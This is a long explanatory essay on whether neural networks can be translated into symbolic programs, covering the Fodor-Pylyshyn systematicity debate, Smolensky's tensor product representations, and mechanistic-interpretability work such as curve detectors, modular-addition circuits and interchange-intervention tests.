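Another argument for connectionism was based on the speed of neurons. In 1982 Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that a neuron takes several milliseconds to respond to its inputs, yet a person can recognise a word or a picture in about half a second. At 5 milliseconds a step, that leaves time for only 100 steps in a row. Computer programs of the time needed thousands or millions of instructions for such tasks, when they could do them at all. Feldman and Ballard concluded that the brain must do a huge number of things at once.

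Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that this argument concerns only the implementation. In their view, it rules out the idea that brains run symbols the way electronic computers do, which nobody believed. They suggested checking any such argument against the VAX, a common computer of the 1980s. Most VAX programs ran one instruction after another, yet the machine's circuits were "massively parallel", with electrical activity in almost the whole device at every moment. (The same point about transistors came up again in the 2023 exchange.) They added that a classical machine can also process many symbols at once, and that nobody knew whether the firing of a neuron was the right unit to count.

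The answer works against the conclusion that minds do not use symbols, but the argument shows more than the answer concedes. If each firing counts as a step, the limit does rule out some algorithms. Adding 1,000 numbers one at a time takes 999 additions in a row. Adding them in pairs, then adding the pair totals in pairs, and so on, takes only 10 rounds if the additions in each round happen at once. Both methods compute the same function and work on symbols, but a brain could run only the second in half a second. As Marr described, the choice of algorithm depends on the mechanisms as well as the problem. A transformer has a similar limit. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it performs a fixed number of steps in sequence for each piece of text it produces, however much it does in parallel. A translation that takes a million steps in a row could compute the same function as such a network, but not by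 the same algorithm.

### Smolensky's approximation thesis

Paul Smolensky thought both sides were wrong about where a network's symbols are. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), he argued partly against the view that networks are a good way to implement ordinary AI programs. He claimed that what a symbolic theorist would represent by one symbol is usually a pattern across many units in a network. He called the activations of single units "subsymbols", which take part in numerical calculation but are not manipulated as symbols.

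In an ordinary computer, a program in a high-level language describes exactly what the machine does, so a person can predict its answers without knowing how the lower levels work. Smolensky denied that a network has an exact description at this level. He held that the exact laws are the equations that govern the units, and that a symbolic account approximates the network's large-scale behaviour, roughly as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. He also compared the relation to the way physicists explain the laws of heat by the motion of molecules, which are not themselves hot or cold.

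The accuracy of the approximation depends on what the person is doing. Smolensky held that a symbolic program describes conscious rule-following well, such as a beginner working through instructions, but only crudely approximates intuition, which includes the fluent use of one's own language. Both run on the same network. The network stores a rule as a pattern of activity, retrieves the pattern when the situation calls for it, and carries out the action the rule describes. With practice, ordinary learning forms connections that lead directly from the situation to the action, and the network no longer needs the slower process of retrieving the rule.

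Smolensky's example of intuition is a model by Rumelhart and McClelland of how children learn the past tense. A young child says "went", later switches to "goed", and eventually returns to "went". A symbolic explanation is that the child first has a rule for "go", then learns a general rule, "add -ed", that overrides it. In the network, the connections that produce "went" do so reliably only while it has learned few verbs, most of them irregular. Once it has learned many regular verbs, the same connections favour "-ed", and the old weights are no longer strong enough to produce "went". Someone translating the early network into a program might write the line "the past tense of go is went". That line would be correct, but only because of which other verbs the network had stored.

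This position denies step 2 for all intuitive processing. A symbolic program cannot fully replace the network because it gets some cases wrong, and a program that gets them all right has to do the units' arithmetic. The position also makes the translation premise a matter of degree, which fidelity can measure. The comparison with physics sets a high standard, because physicists can calculate how large the error of Newton's laws will be at a given speed, so an engineer knows when to trust them. Smolensky made it the task of connectionist theory to explain where and why the symbolic approximation holds, but in 1988 he had no such calculation for networks.

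He was also open about how little networks could then do. He wrote that it was far from clear whether they had enough computational power for high-level tasks such as reasoning. Even so, John McCarthy, a founder of AI research based on logic, took the proposal seriously. In a draft comment, McCarthy (1987), in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, found the subsymbolic level plausible enough to be worth exploring, and thought it even more worthwhile to explore whether the symbolic level is incomplete without it. (Researchers revived the approximation thesis in 2026.)

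### Sentences as sums of vectors

An approximation thesis does not by itself explain why people who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". Smolensky proposed the tensor product representation to explain this, and set it out in full in 1990. It stores a structure as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each part of the structure, called a filler, has a vector, and so does each role that a filler can play. To record that a filler plays a role, we multiply every number in the filler vector by every number in the role vector. We then add up the results for all the parts.

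Suppose the vector for John is (1, 2) and the vector for the girl is (3, 1). The role of the one who loves is (1, 1), and the role of the one who is loved is (1, −1). Multiplying each number in a filler by each number in a role gives four products, so we need four units.

| Unit | John as the one who loves | The girl as the one who is loved | Activation (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 4 |
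| 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 × −1 = −3 | −2 |
| 3 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × −1 = −1 | 1 |

"John loves the girl" is therefore the pattern (4, −2, 3, 1). Swapping the fillers and repeating the procedure gives (4, 2, 3, −1) for "the girl loves John". Every unit's value combines contributions from both John and the girl, so no unit represents only one of them.

We can still recover the parts. To find out who loves, we multiply units 1 and 2 by the two numbers for the lover's role, add the products and halve the sum, then do the same with units 3 and 4. This gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the numbers for John. The other role gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, the numbers for the girl. We halve the sums because each role vector multiplied by itself in this way gives 2. The two answers do not interfere because the role vectors are at right angles (1 × 1 + 1 × −1 = 0).

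With only two numbers in each vector, at most two roles can be at right angles to each other. Suppose we add a third role, the time of the event, with the vector (1, 0), and fill it with "today", (2, 2). The answer to "who loves?" then becomes (2, 3) instead of (1, 2), because half of "today" has been added to it. If (2, 3) is still closer to John than to any other filler, the network can correct the error, but it eventually cannot if many structures share few units. This is one way a symbolic description can be nearly right, with errors that depend on how many structures the network holds relative to its number of units.

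The scheme answers the systematicity argument directly. A network that has vectors for John, the girl and the two roles can form both sentences, and the multiplication works for any fillers. It remained unclear whether the scheme was an alternative to a classical architecture or an implementation of one.

### Do the parts cause anything?

*Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (Fodor and McLaughlin 1991, first published in 1990) argued that the parts of a tensor product cannot explain systematicity, because they are not physically present in the network and so cannot cause anything. A classical machine cannot write "John loves the girl" without writing "John", so the word is physically there and can cause what happens next. When a network represents the sentence as the vector (4, −2, 3, 1), its units never take the values (1, 1, 2, 2), the pattern for John as the one who loves.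 That pattern is one of two vectors that add up to the total, and endless other pairs give the same total. Fodor and McLaughlin also required an explanation to show that systematicity follows from the architecture as a matter of law, and a network can just as well be built without systematicity.

In the numerical example, reversing the signs of units 2 and 4 turns "John loves the girl", (4, −2, 3, 1), into "the girl loves John", (4, 2, 3, −1). The same operation exchanges the two people in any sentence of this form, because reversing the second number of each role vector turns one role into the other. It takes four connections with weights of 1 or −1, and works without extracting John or the girl from the vector. The operation depends on the structure of the sentence, although the network never stores the sentence's parts separately.

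David Chalmers showed in 1990 that networks can learn operations of this kind. He trained one network, of a type designed by Jordan Pollack, to compress the words of a sentence into one vector and unpack them again. His data were 125 short active sentences, such as "John love Michael", and their passives. He trained a second network to turn the vector of an active sentence into the vector of its passive without unpacking it. In the main test, he gave the second network the vectors of sentences left out of its training, and its outputs unpacked into the correct passives.

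The experiment refutes the claim that only classical parts can support operations on structure. It is weaker evidence about human systematicity, because the vocabulary consisted of five names and five verbs, and the compressing network had already processed each name in both positions. It did not end the argument. Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *On being systematically connectionist*, wrote that they knew of no major supporter of the classical view who had conceded in print that connectionists had explained systematicity without a classical architecture. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, defended Smolensky's scheme as an explanation that does not implement a classical architecture. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, rejected a newer version, in which vectors encode the tree diagrams that linguists draw for sentences.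 *Connectionist Languages of Thought* argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but that their conclusion survives the proposed counterexamples, including those of Smolensky and Chalmers.

The demand for a law is hard for anyone to meet. Hadley, a computer scientist, pointed out that if Fodor and McLaughlin's analysis were correct, it was doubtful that any existing connectionist system would do better than Smolensky's. He also disputed their appeal to necessity. With an extra line, a programmer can make a classical program that handles "John loves the girl" and rejects "the girl loves John". The program would be strange, but its data would still be structured expressions. So classical architecture makes systematicity easy but does not guarantee it, and much the same is true of tensor products.

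Whether the parts are physically separate matters less for translation. The four-unit network has an exact symbolic description, "exchange the two names", which holds for every pair of names. If Smolensky is right about causes, the network is not a classical machine, but a person can still write down what it does in a line of code. Fodor and McLaughlin's objection would matter for translation if changing a supposed part had no predictable effect on the output, which researchers could later test by experiment.

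### Sixteen propositions in one set of weights

In a 1990 paper about beliefs, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon made a different case against separate parts. People usually explain an action by picking out particular beliefs. Suppose Alice believes that her office is the place to read her e-mail and that her assistant is there. If she goes to the office, it makes sense to ask which belief led her there and which played no role that day. Asking this assumes that beliefs are separate and can act one at a time.

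To see whether a network could store information this way, Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained one with 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit to judge 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur". The input units encoded the proposition, and the output was close to 1 for true and close to 0 for false. There were 64 connections into the hidden units and 4 out of them, and each could affect the answer to many of the propositions. They could not identify any weights that stored only "dogs have fur". They then trained a second network on the same propositions plus one more. Its weights differed throughout from the first network's, and the two networks had no common part that could count as the shared belief about dogs. They concluded that if the mind works like this, there are no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

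The network can still be translated into a symbolic program. A list of 16 propositions, each marked true or false, gives the same answers for the intended inputs. The argument casts doubt on the claim that this list is the network's algorithm. Deleting an entry from the list leaves the other 15 unchanged, while changing a weight in the network can disturb several answers at once. So the list matches the network's answers but wrongly predicts how they change when someone alters the network.

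The philosopher Andy Clark replied that Ramsey, Stich and Garon had looked for beliefs at the wrong level. Units and weights can look mixed even when the patterns of activation are orderly. He pointed to cluster analysis, which groups similar patterns, then groups those groups, until all the patterns are in a single tree. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg had applied it to NETtalk, a network they trained in the 1980s to pronounce English text. They averaged the hidden activations for each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound. The main division in the tree separated vowels from consonants, although nobody had given the network that distinction. Networks that started from different random weights developed very different weights but similar trees. Clark concluded that two networks could share a description that was not apparent from their weights, and that the same could be true of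 a belief about dogs.

Cluster analysis supports a weaker form of step 1, because it can produce a simpler description even when the weights look unreadable. But it describes the activations while the network is answering. Ramsey, Stich and Garon also asked where a belief is when nobody is using it, and at those times only the weights exist. A cluster also has the weakness Fodor and Pylyshyn found in node labels. The researcher adds the name "vowel" afterwards, and the cluster tree does not show that the rest of the network responds to the difference between vowels and consonants.

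### Later tests on trained networks

Systematicity became easier to test once researchers separated its degrees. In the 1990s Hadley examined several networks that looked like counterexamples to Fodor and Pylyshyn, including language networks by Jeffrey Elman and by Mark St. John and McClelland. He asked whether a network could handle words in grammatical positions where they had never appeared in training. He called this ability "strong systematicity" and concluded that none of the networks had shown it. People do this easily; for example, someone who learns the verb "to dax" can immediately understand "dax twice".

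Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni ran a large test of this kind in 2018, in *Generalization without Systematicity*. They trained recurrent networks to turn commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes "WALK WALK". When they chose the training commands at random, the networks got more than 99% of the remaining commands right. In another test, they trained the networks on "jump" by itself and on many commands that combined other verbs with words like "twice", but on none that combined "jump" with such words. The best network got only about 1% of the "jump" combinations right, the kind of gap Fodor and Pylyshyn had predicted thirty years earlier.

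In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni changed the training and got a very different result. They trained a transformer on many small tasks in which the meanings of the words kept changing, so it had to work out each new word from a few examples and combine it with the rest. Its error rate on the "jump" test fell below 1%, but it failed every time on commands that required longer sequences of actions than any in training. The "jump" result counts against the claim that only a classical architecture can produce systematic behaviour. But Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked what makes minds systematic, and this network was systematic because its training was designed to make it so.

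Large language models also have gaps that look like the ones Fodor and Pylyshyn described. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it correctly named the celebrity child 33% of the time. But models have little trouble with the reverse question when the fact is in the prompt, so the gap is in what they can recall rather than in what they can understand.

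In *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2019), Thomas McCoy, Tal Linzen, Ewan Dunbar and Smolensky looked for Smolensky's sums inside trained networks. They trained recurrent networks to encode a sequence of digits as a vector and then reproduce the sequence. They then searched for filler and role vectors whose products added up to nearly the same vector. The fit was close enough that the network could usually reproduce the right digits when given this sum instead of its own encoding. The result was much weaker for four networks trained on natural sentences. A bag of words, which records the words of a sentence but not their order, approximated their vectors almost as well as more elaborate structures did. Whether a network has tensor product structure therefore seems to depend on whether its training task requires it to track order.

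In 2020 Paul Soulos, McCoy, Linzen and Smolensky tested whether such parts have effects, using a network trained on Lake and Baroni's commands. The four units above can illustrate the test. Let Mary be (2, 0). To replace John with Mary, we subtract John's contribution, (1, 1, 2, 2), from (4, −2, 3, 1) and add Mary's, (2, 2, 0, 0). This gives (5, −1, 1, −1), which decodes to "Mary loves the girl". Soulos and colleagues changed the encoding of a command in this way, for example by swapping one verb for another, and the network's output usually changed as their symbolic analysis predicted. If the parts played no role in the computation, these changes would have had no reliable effect. Fodor and McLaughlin could still deny that the parts are physically separate, but their claim that such parts cannot affect behaviour is hard to defend for this network.

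By 2025 researchers had found symbol-like steps in a large language model that nobody had designed to contain them. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Yukang Yang and colleagues, studies how Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters completes patterns such as "A B A" with arbitrary words. It describes three stages. Early in the network, some components convert words into something like variables, which record that the first and third words are the same. Components in the middle layers predict the next variable in the pattern, and later ones look up the word that belongs to it. For this task at least, the description resembles Newell and Simon's account, in which processes operate on expressions regardless of their contents.

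*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* concludes that the ability to combine ideas and produce new ones no longer shows that a mind is symbolic, because modern networks now do both in ways that people once took as evidence for symbols in the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn would have resisted this conclusion. The paper also points out that the networks learned from text and code, which people had produced using symbolic systems. For step 4, this leaves open how much of the structure in a trained network came from the training and how much was already in what people had written.

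## 2020 to 2025: algorithms read out of weights, and how to tell whether they are the right ones

Step 1 of the argument treats interpreting a network as finding a simpler formal description of it, and some researchers define their work in almost those words. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms". Since 2020 researchers have read a few such algorithms out of networks not designed to be readable. Two of them, a curve detector and a method of addition, became examples in the 2023 exchange. Researchers have found it harder to test whether a network uses the algorithm they read out of it.

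### Ten units that respond to curves

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network that sorts photographs into categories. Convolutional means that it applies the same weights at every position in the image, so a unit that responds to a pattern in one place responds to it everywhere. In *Curve Detectors*, Nick Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in one of its middle layers. Each unit responds to curves facing a particular direction, and responds less as the curve turns away from it. Together, the ten cover most directions. The network learned these units even though it was trained only to name the right category.

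The researchers had to rule out other explanations. One of the units might have been a clock detector, for example, since many of the photographs that excite it most strongly show clocks. They searched for images that would excite it as much as possible and got curves every time, even when the search rewarded variety. They also drew their own curves, and some of these pushed the activation 24 standard deviations above its average. Angles excited the unit less, but its response grew as the researchers rounded them off. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how the unit had responded, and his labels roughly matched its activations.

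The match was far from perfect. The unit fires in about 11% of cases, usually weakly, and Cammarata had not labelled many of the weak cases as curves. Weighted by how strongly they excite the unit, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the total. Many of the other images turned out to contain faint curves that he had missed, and the researchers attributed some of the rest to noise. They also found that barely perceptible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations, which someone who knew only that the unit "detects curves" would not expect.

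The weights show how the curve units work. Early layers of InceptionV1 respond to edges, later units combine edges into lines, and the curve units combine lines and rougher curves. A unit for an arch, for example, has positive weights from units for rising lines on the left, level lines at the top and falling lines on the right. The other curve units follow the same pattern, rotated. Building them takes about 50,000 weights, but the repetition reduces what a person has to understand by a factor of about 50.

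*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) tested the explanation by using it to build units by hand. Chris Olah wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network, with hundreds of units in five layers, without looking at the weights of InceptionV1. The hand-made units responded to drawn curves in approximately the same way as the trained ones across a range of sizes and orientations, but could not handle the colours and textures that the trained units handle. The comparison measured only the units' responses, not how well InceptionV1 would classify photographs with the hand-made units in place of its own.

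This is a short description of a large set of weights, as step 1 requires, and it was good enough to build from. But Olah's program generates a network that still detects curves by adding up weighted inputs, not by applying rules about named variables. Curves are also an easy case, because many other units respond to several unrelated things. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1. These re-express a layer's activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. At least some of the units that people had been unable to interpret contribute to features that people can interpret. The new features also included more curve detectors, for directions that the original units had covered poorly.

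### Addition on a circle

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, recovered a complete algorithm from a much smaller network, a one-layer transformer. They trained it to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 50 + 70 gives 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first the network got the training pairs right and the others wrong, as if it had memorised a list. Much later, it began to get the others right too.

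By then, the weights showed, the network was treating numbers as positions on a circle. Choose a whole number k, called a frequency, and give each number a the angle 2πka/113. For each of a few frequencies, the network does the following:

1. It converts a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles.
2. It combines these into the sine and cosine of the summed angle, using identities such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.
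3. It gives every candidate answer c, from 0 to 112, the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

The network then adds up each candidate's scores and picks the highest total. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here only if a + b − c is a multiple of 113. For 50 + 70, the score at each frequency k is cos(2πk(120 − c)/113), so 7 is the only candidate that scores 1. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows the scores for four candidates under the simplifying assumption that all five frequencies count equally.

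| Candidate c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 23 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

At frequency 14 alone, the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998, so a tiny arithmetic error could put it above the correct answer, 7. The other frequencies lower its score. With all five, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 23 and 104, at 2.6 each, so the network can make small errors and still choose 7.

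Nanda and colleagues checked the formula against the network in several ways. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. They also tried ablation, which means removing parts of the network's computation and measuring the effect. The network did no better than chance without the five frequencies, and slightly better than before without the others. Smolensky had expected symbolic accounts to be approximations, and an exact account to require describing the units. In this network, most of what the formula leaves out seems to be noise that makes the answers worse.

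The formula is short and explicit, and it could run in place of the network, but it is an odd way to add. A programmer who knew only the task would write "the remainder of a + b after division by 113", which computes the same function with a different algorithm.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls Nanda's algorithm the clock and describes another that some networks learn for the same task, the pizza. A pizza network averages the positions of a and b on the circle, which gives the midpoint of the straight line between them. The midpoint's direction from the centre is enough to work out the sum. But the farther apart a and b are, the closer the midpoint is to the centre, and if they are exactly opposite, it has no direction. At each frequency, the pizza's score is therefore the clock's score multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/113)|.

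For 50 + 70 at frequency 14, the two numbers lie almost opposite each other, so this factor is only 0.07. At the other four frequencies it is 0.82, 0.69, 0.21 and 0.80. The total for the correct answer falls from 5 to about 2.6, which is still higher than the total for any other answer. For 60 + 60, which has the same sum, all five factors are 1 and the total stays at 5. A clock network gives both problems the same scores, so comparing a network's scores on the two problems shows which of the two algorithms it uses.

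Small changes in a network's settings or its random starting weights were enough to change which algorithm it learned, and some networks ran more than one side by side. A person who has translated one network therefore can't assume that the translation fits the next, even if both learned the same task from the same data. (At a more abstract level, the two algorithms may still count as one solution.)

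### Swapping values between runs

Ablation shows that a part matters, but not what it contributes. When Olah and colleagues removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks from an image network, the network misclassified right-facing animals. That fits the label they had given the detector, but removing it tests only how the network behaves without the detector, not how it responds to the detector's other values.

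In 2021 Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed a more informative test, the interchange intervention. An experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and records an internal value. The experimenter then runs the network on another input, the base, replacing the same internal value with the recorded one, and makes the corresponding swap in the program that is supposed to describe the network. If the description is right, the network and the program should give the same output. A program that passes this test for every swap is a causal abstraction of the network, and the share of swaps it passes is its interchange-intervention accuracy.

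The exclusive-or network from the first section has one hidden unit that computes "x or y" and a second that computes "x and y". With 1 and 0 as the base input and 1 and 1 as the source input, copying the second unit's activation from the source run into the base run changes it from 0 to 1. The difference between the two hidden activations is then 1 − 1 = 0, so the output unit is off. In the three-line program, the same swap sets "both" to true, which makes the answer false. The two outputs match, as they do for the other 15 combinations of base and source.

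The same test can be applied to the rival program, "x without y, or y without x", by matching its first variable, "x without y", to the first hidden unit. With 1 and 1 as the base and 1 and 0 as the source, the program answers true after the swap, but the network outputs 0 because both of its hidden units are on. The program gives the right answer for all four ordinary inputs but passes only 10 of the 16 swaps, an accuracy of 62.5%.

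In a trained network, a variable may be spread across several units. If it corresponds to the sum of two units' activations, for example, swapping either unit alone would disturb other information. We can instead rotate the axes by 45 degrees so that one axis runs along the sum, swap the value on that axis, and rotate back. Geiger and colleagues later automated this with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a rotation that makes as many swaps as possible succeed. The rotation is one kind of alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges a layer's activations so that the program's variables occupy separate coordinates.

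Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in 2022, tests a hypothesis about a network by making changes that should not matter if the hypothesis is right. According to the three-line program, the second hidden unit matters only because it records whether both inputs are on. Replacing its activation for 1 and 0 with its activation for 0 and 0 should therefore not affect performance. The researchers make all the replacements that a hypothesis allows at once, and measure how much of the network's performance remains. If the hypothesis omits something important, some of these replacements will lower performance.

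### Rocks that run programs

Philosophers had already identified a problem with matching programs to objects. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movement in it had the same structure as the program.

Putnam's method works for the two-state automaton that checks whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Given the symbols 1, 1 and 0, it goes from "even" to "odd", back to "even", and stays there. A rock passes through four slightly different physical states in the same time. Label the second of them "odd" and the other three "even", and the rock has gone through the automaton's states in the right order. (Kolen's complaint in 1993 about automata that exist only in an observer's measurements is closely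 related.)

David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, answered that the match must also hold for what would have happened with other inputs. If the second symbol had been 0, the automaton would have stayed in "odd", but the rock would still have gone on to its third state, which is labeled "even". So the labels fit the history Putnam used to choose them but fail for others.

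Chalmers found that this requirement was not enough. An object with a clock and a dial can satisfy it for any automaton that takes no input, because the dial setting and the time together can stand for any state. He therefore added a second requirement. A program's state usually has several parts, and each must correspond to a separate part of the object, with the right effects on the others. "Either" and "both" are two such parts. Very few objects would satisfy this for a sizable program.

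Interchange interventions test Chalmers's first requirement, since every swap creates a situation that would not otherwise arise. The original form of causal abstraction also met his second requirement, by giving each variable its own units. Alignment maps relax this second requirement, because they mix all the units in a layer before separating the variables. How much this matters depends on which maps we allow.

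### Any algorithm for any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow every reversible map, the test no longer distinguishes between algorithms. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends, as strings of text do.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer retains all the information in the input.
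3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units and layers to hold the program's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, any program for the task has some map under which it passes every swap, as long as actual inputs can produce the swapped values. Roughly, the map can act as a lookup table. Each input leaves a different pattern of activations, so the map can identify the input from its pattern and assign the values the program's variables should have. After a swap, it can choose activations that lead to the output the program requires. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

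The theorem does not apply to the small exclusive-or network, because the network breaks the second assumption. Its hidden units have the same activations for 1 and 0 as for 0 and 1, so no map can recover "x without y" from them, and the rival program fails whatever map we choose. Large networks may rarely lose information so completely. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random starting weights almost surely keeps all the information about its input, if we ignore rounding.

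They also tested how easily training can find such maps. In their first task, the network received four vectors of four numbers each and had to say whether two comparisons, "the first equals the second" and "the third equals the fourth", have the same result. The proposed program makes both comparisons and then compares the results. Rotations matched this program to a trained network well in the early layers but much less well in the third, which would usually suggest that the two comparisons are present early on and gone by the third layer. Flexible non-linear maps removed this apparent difference, with nearly perfect accuracy in every layer. The most flexible map still reached more than 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

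The second task used language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million weights. The model had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The candidate program has one internal variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or second of the pair. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the program perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers aligned the program with it nearly perfectly at every stage, including before training.

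In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues did not get every program to fit every network. In the first task, one candidate program copied the first vector and worked out everything else at the end. Its accuracy stayed near 50% for every kind of map, which they attribute to maps that were too small. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low.

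This second failure suggests that the computation was happening in the map. A random network has not learned who gave the mango to whom, but it passes on a scrambled copy of the sentence. A map with eight trained layers can unscramble the copy and learn the task itself, at least for names it was trained on. The map and the network together then behave like the program, although the network supplies little more than the map's input.

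One remedy is to allow only rotations and other linear maps. For the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose and fell roughly with the model's own ability, as we would hope if they were detecting something real. But this restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some variables are stored in other ways. They found the linear result intuitively appealing but could not justify the intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network on the task, so they too may learn part of the task. The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps may miss real variables, while unrestricted maps may find variables that the map created.

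Their other suggestions are to test maps on new kinds of input, as they did with the names, and to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers faced the same trade-off with probes, small models that they train to read a property out of a network's activations. A large probe can learn to compute the property itself instead of finding it in the activations. One answer was to measure the probe's description length along with its accuracy.

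It makes sense to count the map as part of the description in translation too, because a one-line program is not a simple description of a network if connecting the two takes eight layers of trained weights. Many of the trivial matches are then no longer simple enough for step 1. This doesn't settle where to draw the line, because nobody has a principled way to weigh a slightly simpler map against a slightly more accurate one.

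### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Restricting the maps does not guarantee a single answer either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute exclusive or and then searched it for every explanation that passes the usual tests. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, which made it small enough to search its parts exhaustively.

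They tried both of the usual routes. The first starts with a circuit. They deleted parts of the network and found 85 different circuits that could still compute "exclusive or" without a mistake. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its units as logic gates such as "and" and "or", so that every unit's activations fit its gate. Each circuit had about 536 such readings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

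The second route starts with an algorithm. Using "and", "or" and "not" up to a fixed depth, they counted 56 different formulas for exclusive or. For two of these, they searched for units that could stand for the formula's intermediate steps with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. They found 159 matches, including some for each formula. So the test that rejected "x without y, or y without x" for the smallest exclusive-or network can accept two different formulas when a network has a few more units.

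These totals make translation look harder than it is. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units, but someone who wants only the program can ignore that difference. The totals already exclude trivial variants, such as swapping the labels 0 and 1 throughout. Even ignoring location, though, two different formulas remain, each with a perfect score.

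The median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first route, and from 8 to 3,700 by the second, as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. No network had exactly one explanation by the first route, and fewer than 2% did by the second. These counts are too low for the larger networks because the search skipped the circuits that used most of the network.

Spare capacity seems to be part of the reason a network has so many explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations for each gate fell as gates were added, up to about four. This gives some reason to hope that a language model, which does a great many things with the same weights, has fewer explanations for each behaviour. They did not test language models, but they did train a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and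 found 3,209 circuits that worked perfectly in its last few layers. The earlier layers were too large to search, but if they contain even one working circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubted that having one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different one. They suggest stricter tests that would require an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states and include a causal reason for every part it leaves out. Another option is to require an explanation to pass several unrelated tests, as biologists do. Méloux and colleagues also consider the possibility that no approach will single out one explanation. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions,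 so no experiment can distinguish them.

### Whether there has to be one right algorithm

Philosophers of interpretability disagree about how much this matters. Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts. They point out that the number of features a sparse autoencoder finds depends on the settings its user chooses, and that researchers treat this as a fault only because they expect a single correct list. In their view, a good decomposition helps people understand, predict and change the network, and the best one for controlling a model's output may differ from the best one for detecting deception.

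Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that every network has a unique ideal explanation, which consists of its own computations over the representations it has learned. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the network's activations at each layer, for some range of inputs. This gives researchers a definite target. But a program's variables are "true" or "false" and a network's activations are lists of numbers, so researchers still have to choose a map between them before they can judge whether they match. This is the same choice that troubled Sutter and colleagues.

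The disagreement makes little difference for step 2, because all 56 formulas for exclusive or give the same answers for the four intended inputs, and any of them could run in the network's place. But an engineer who wants to predict the effect of altering the network, for instance by disabling a unit or training it further, has to pick a formula and a place for it in the network. Two choices that have both passed every swap so far may give different predictions.

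## 2023: the claim that an interpretable AI could have been written by hand

Even if researchers could agree on the algorithm a network uses and write it out as a program, steps 4 and 5 would still need a defence. It wouldn't follow that anyone could have written the program without the network, or that intelligence in general doesn't require networks. People argued about both steps in April 2023 on LessWrong, where many participants worry about the dangers of AI.

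### The post and its main critic

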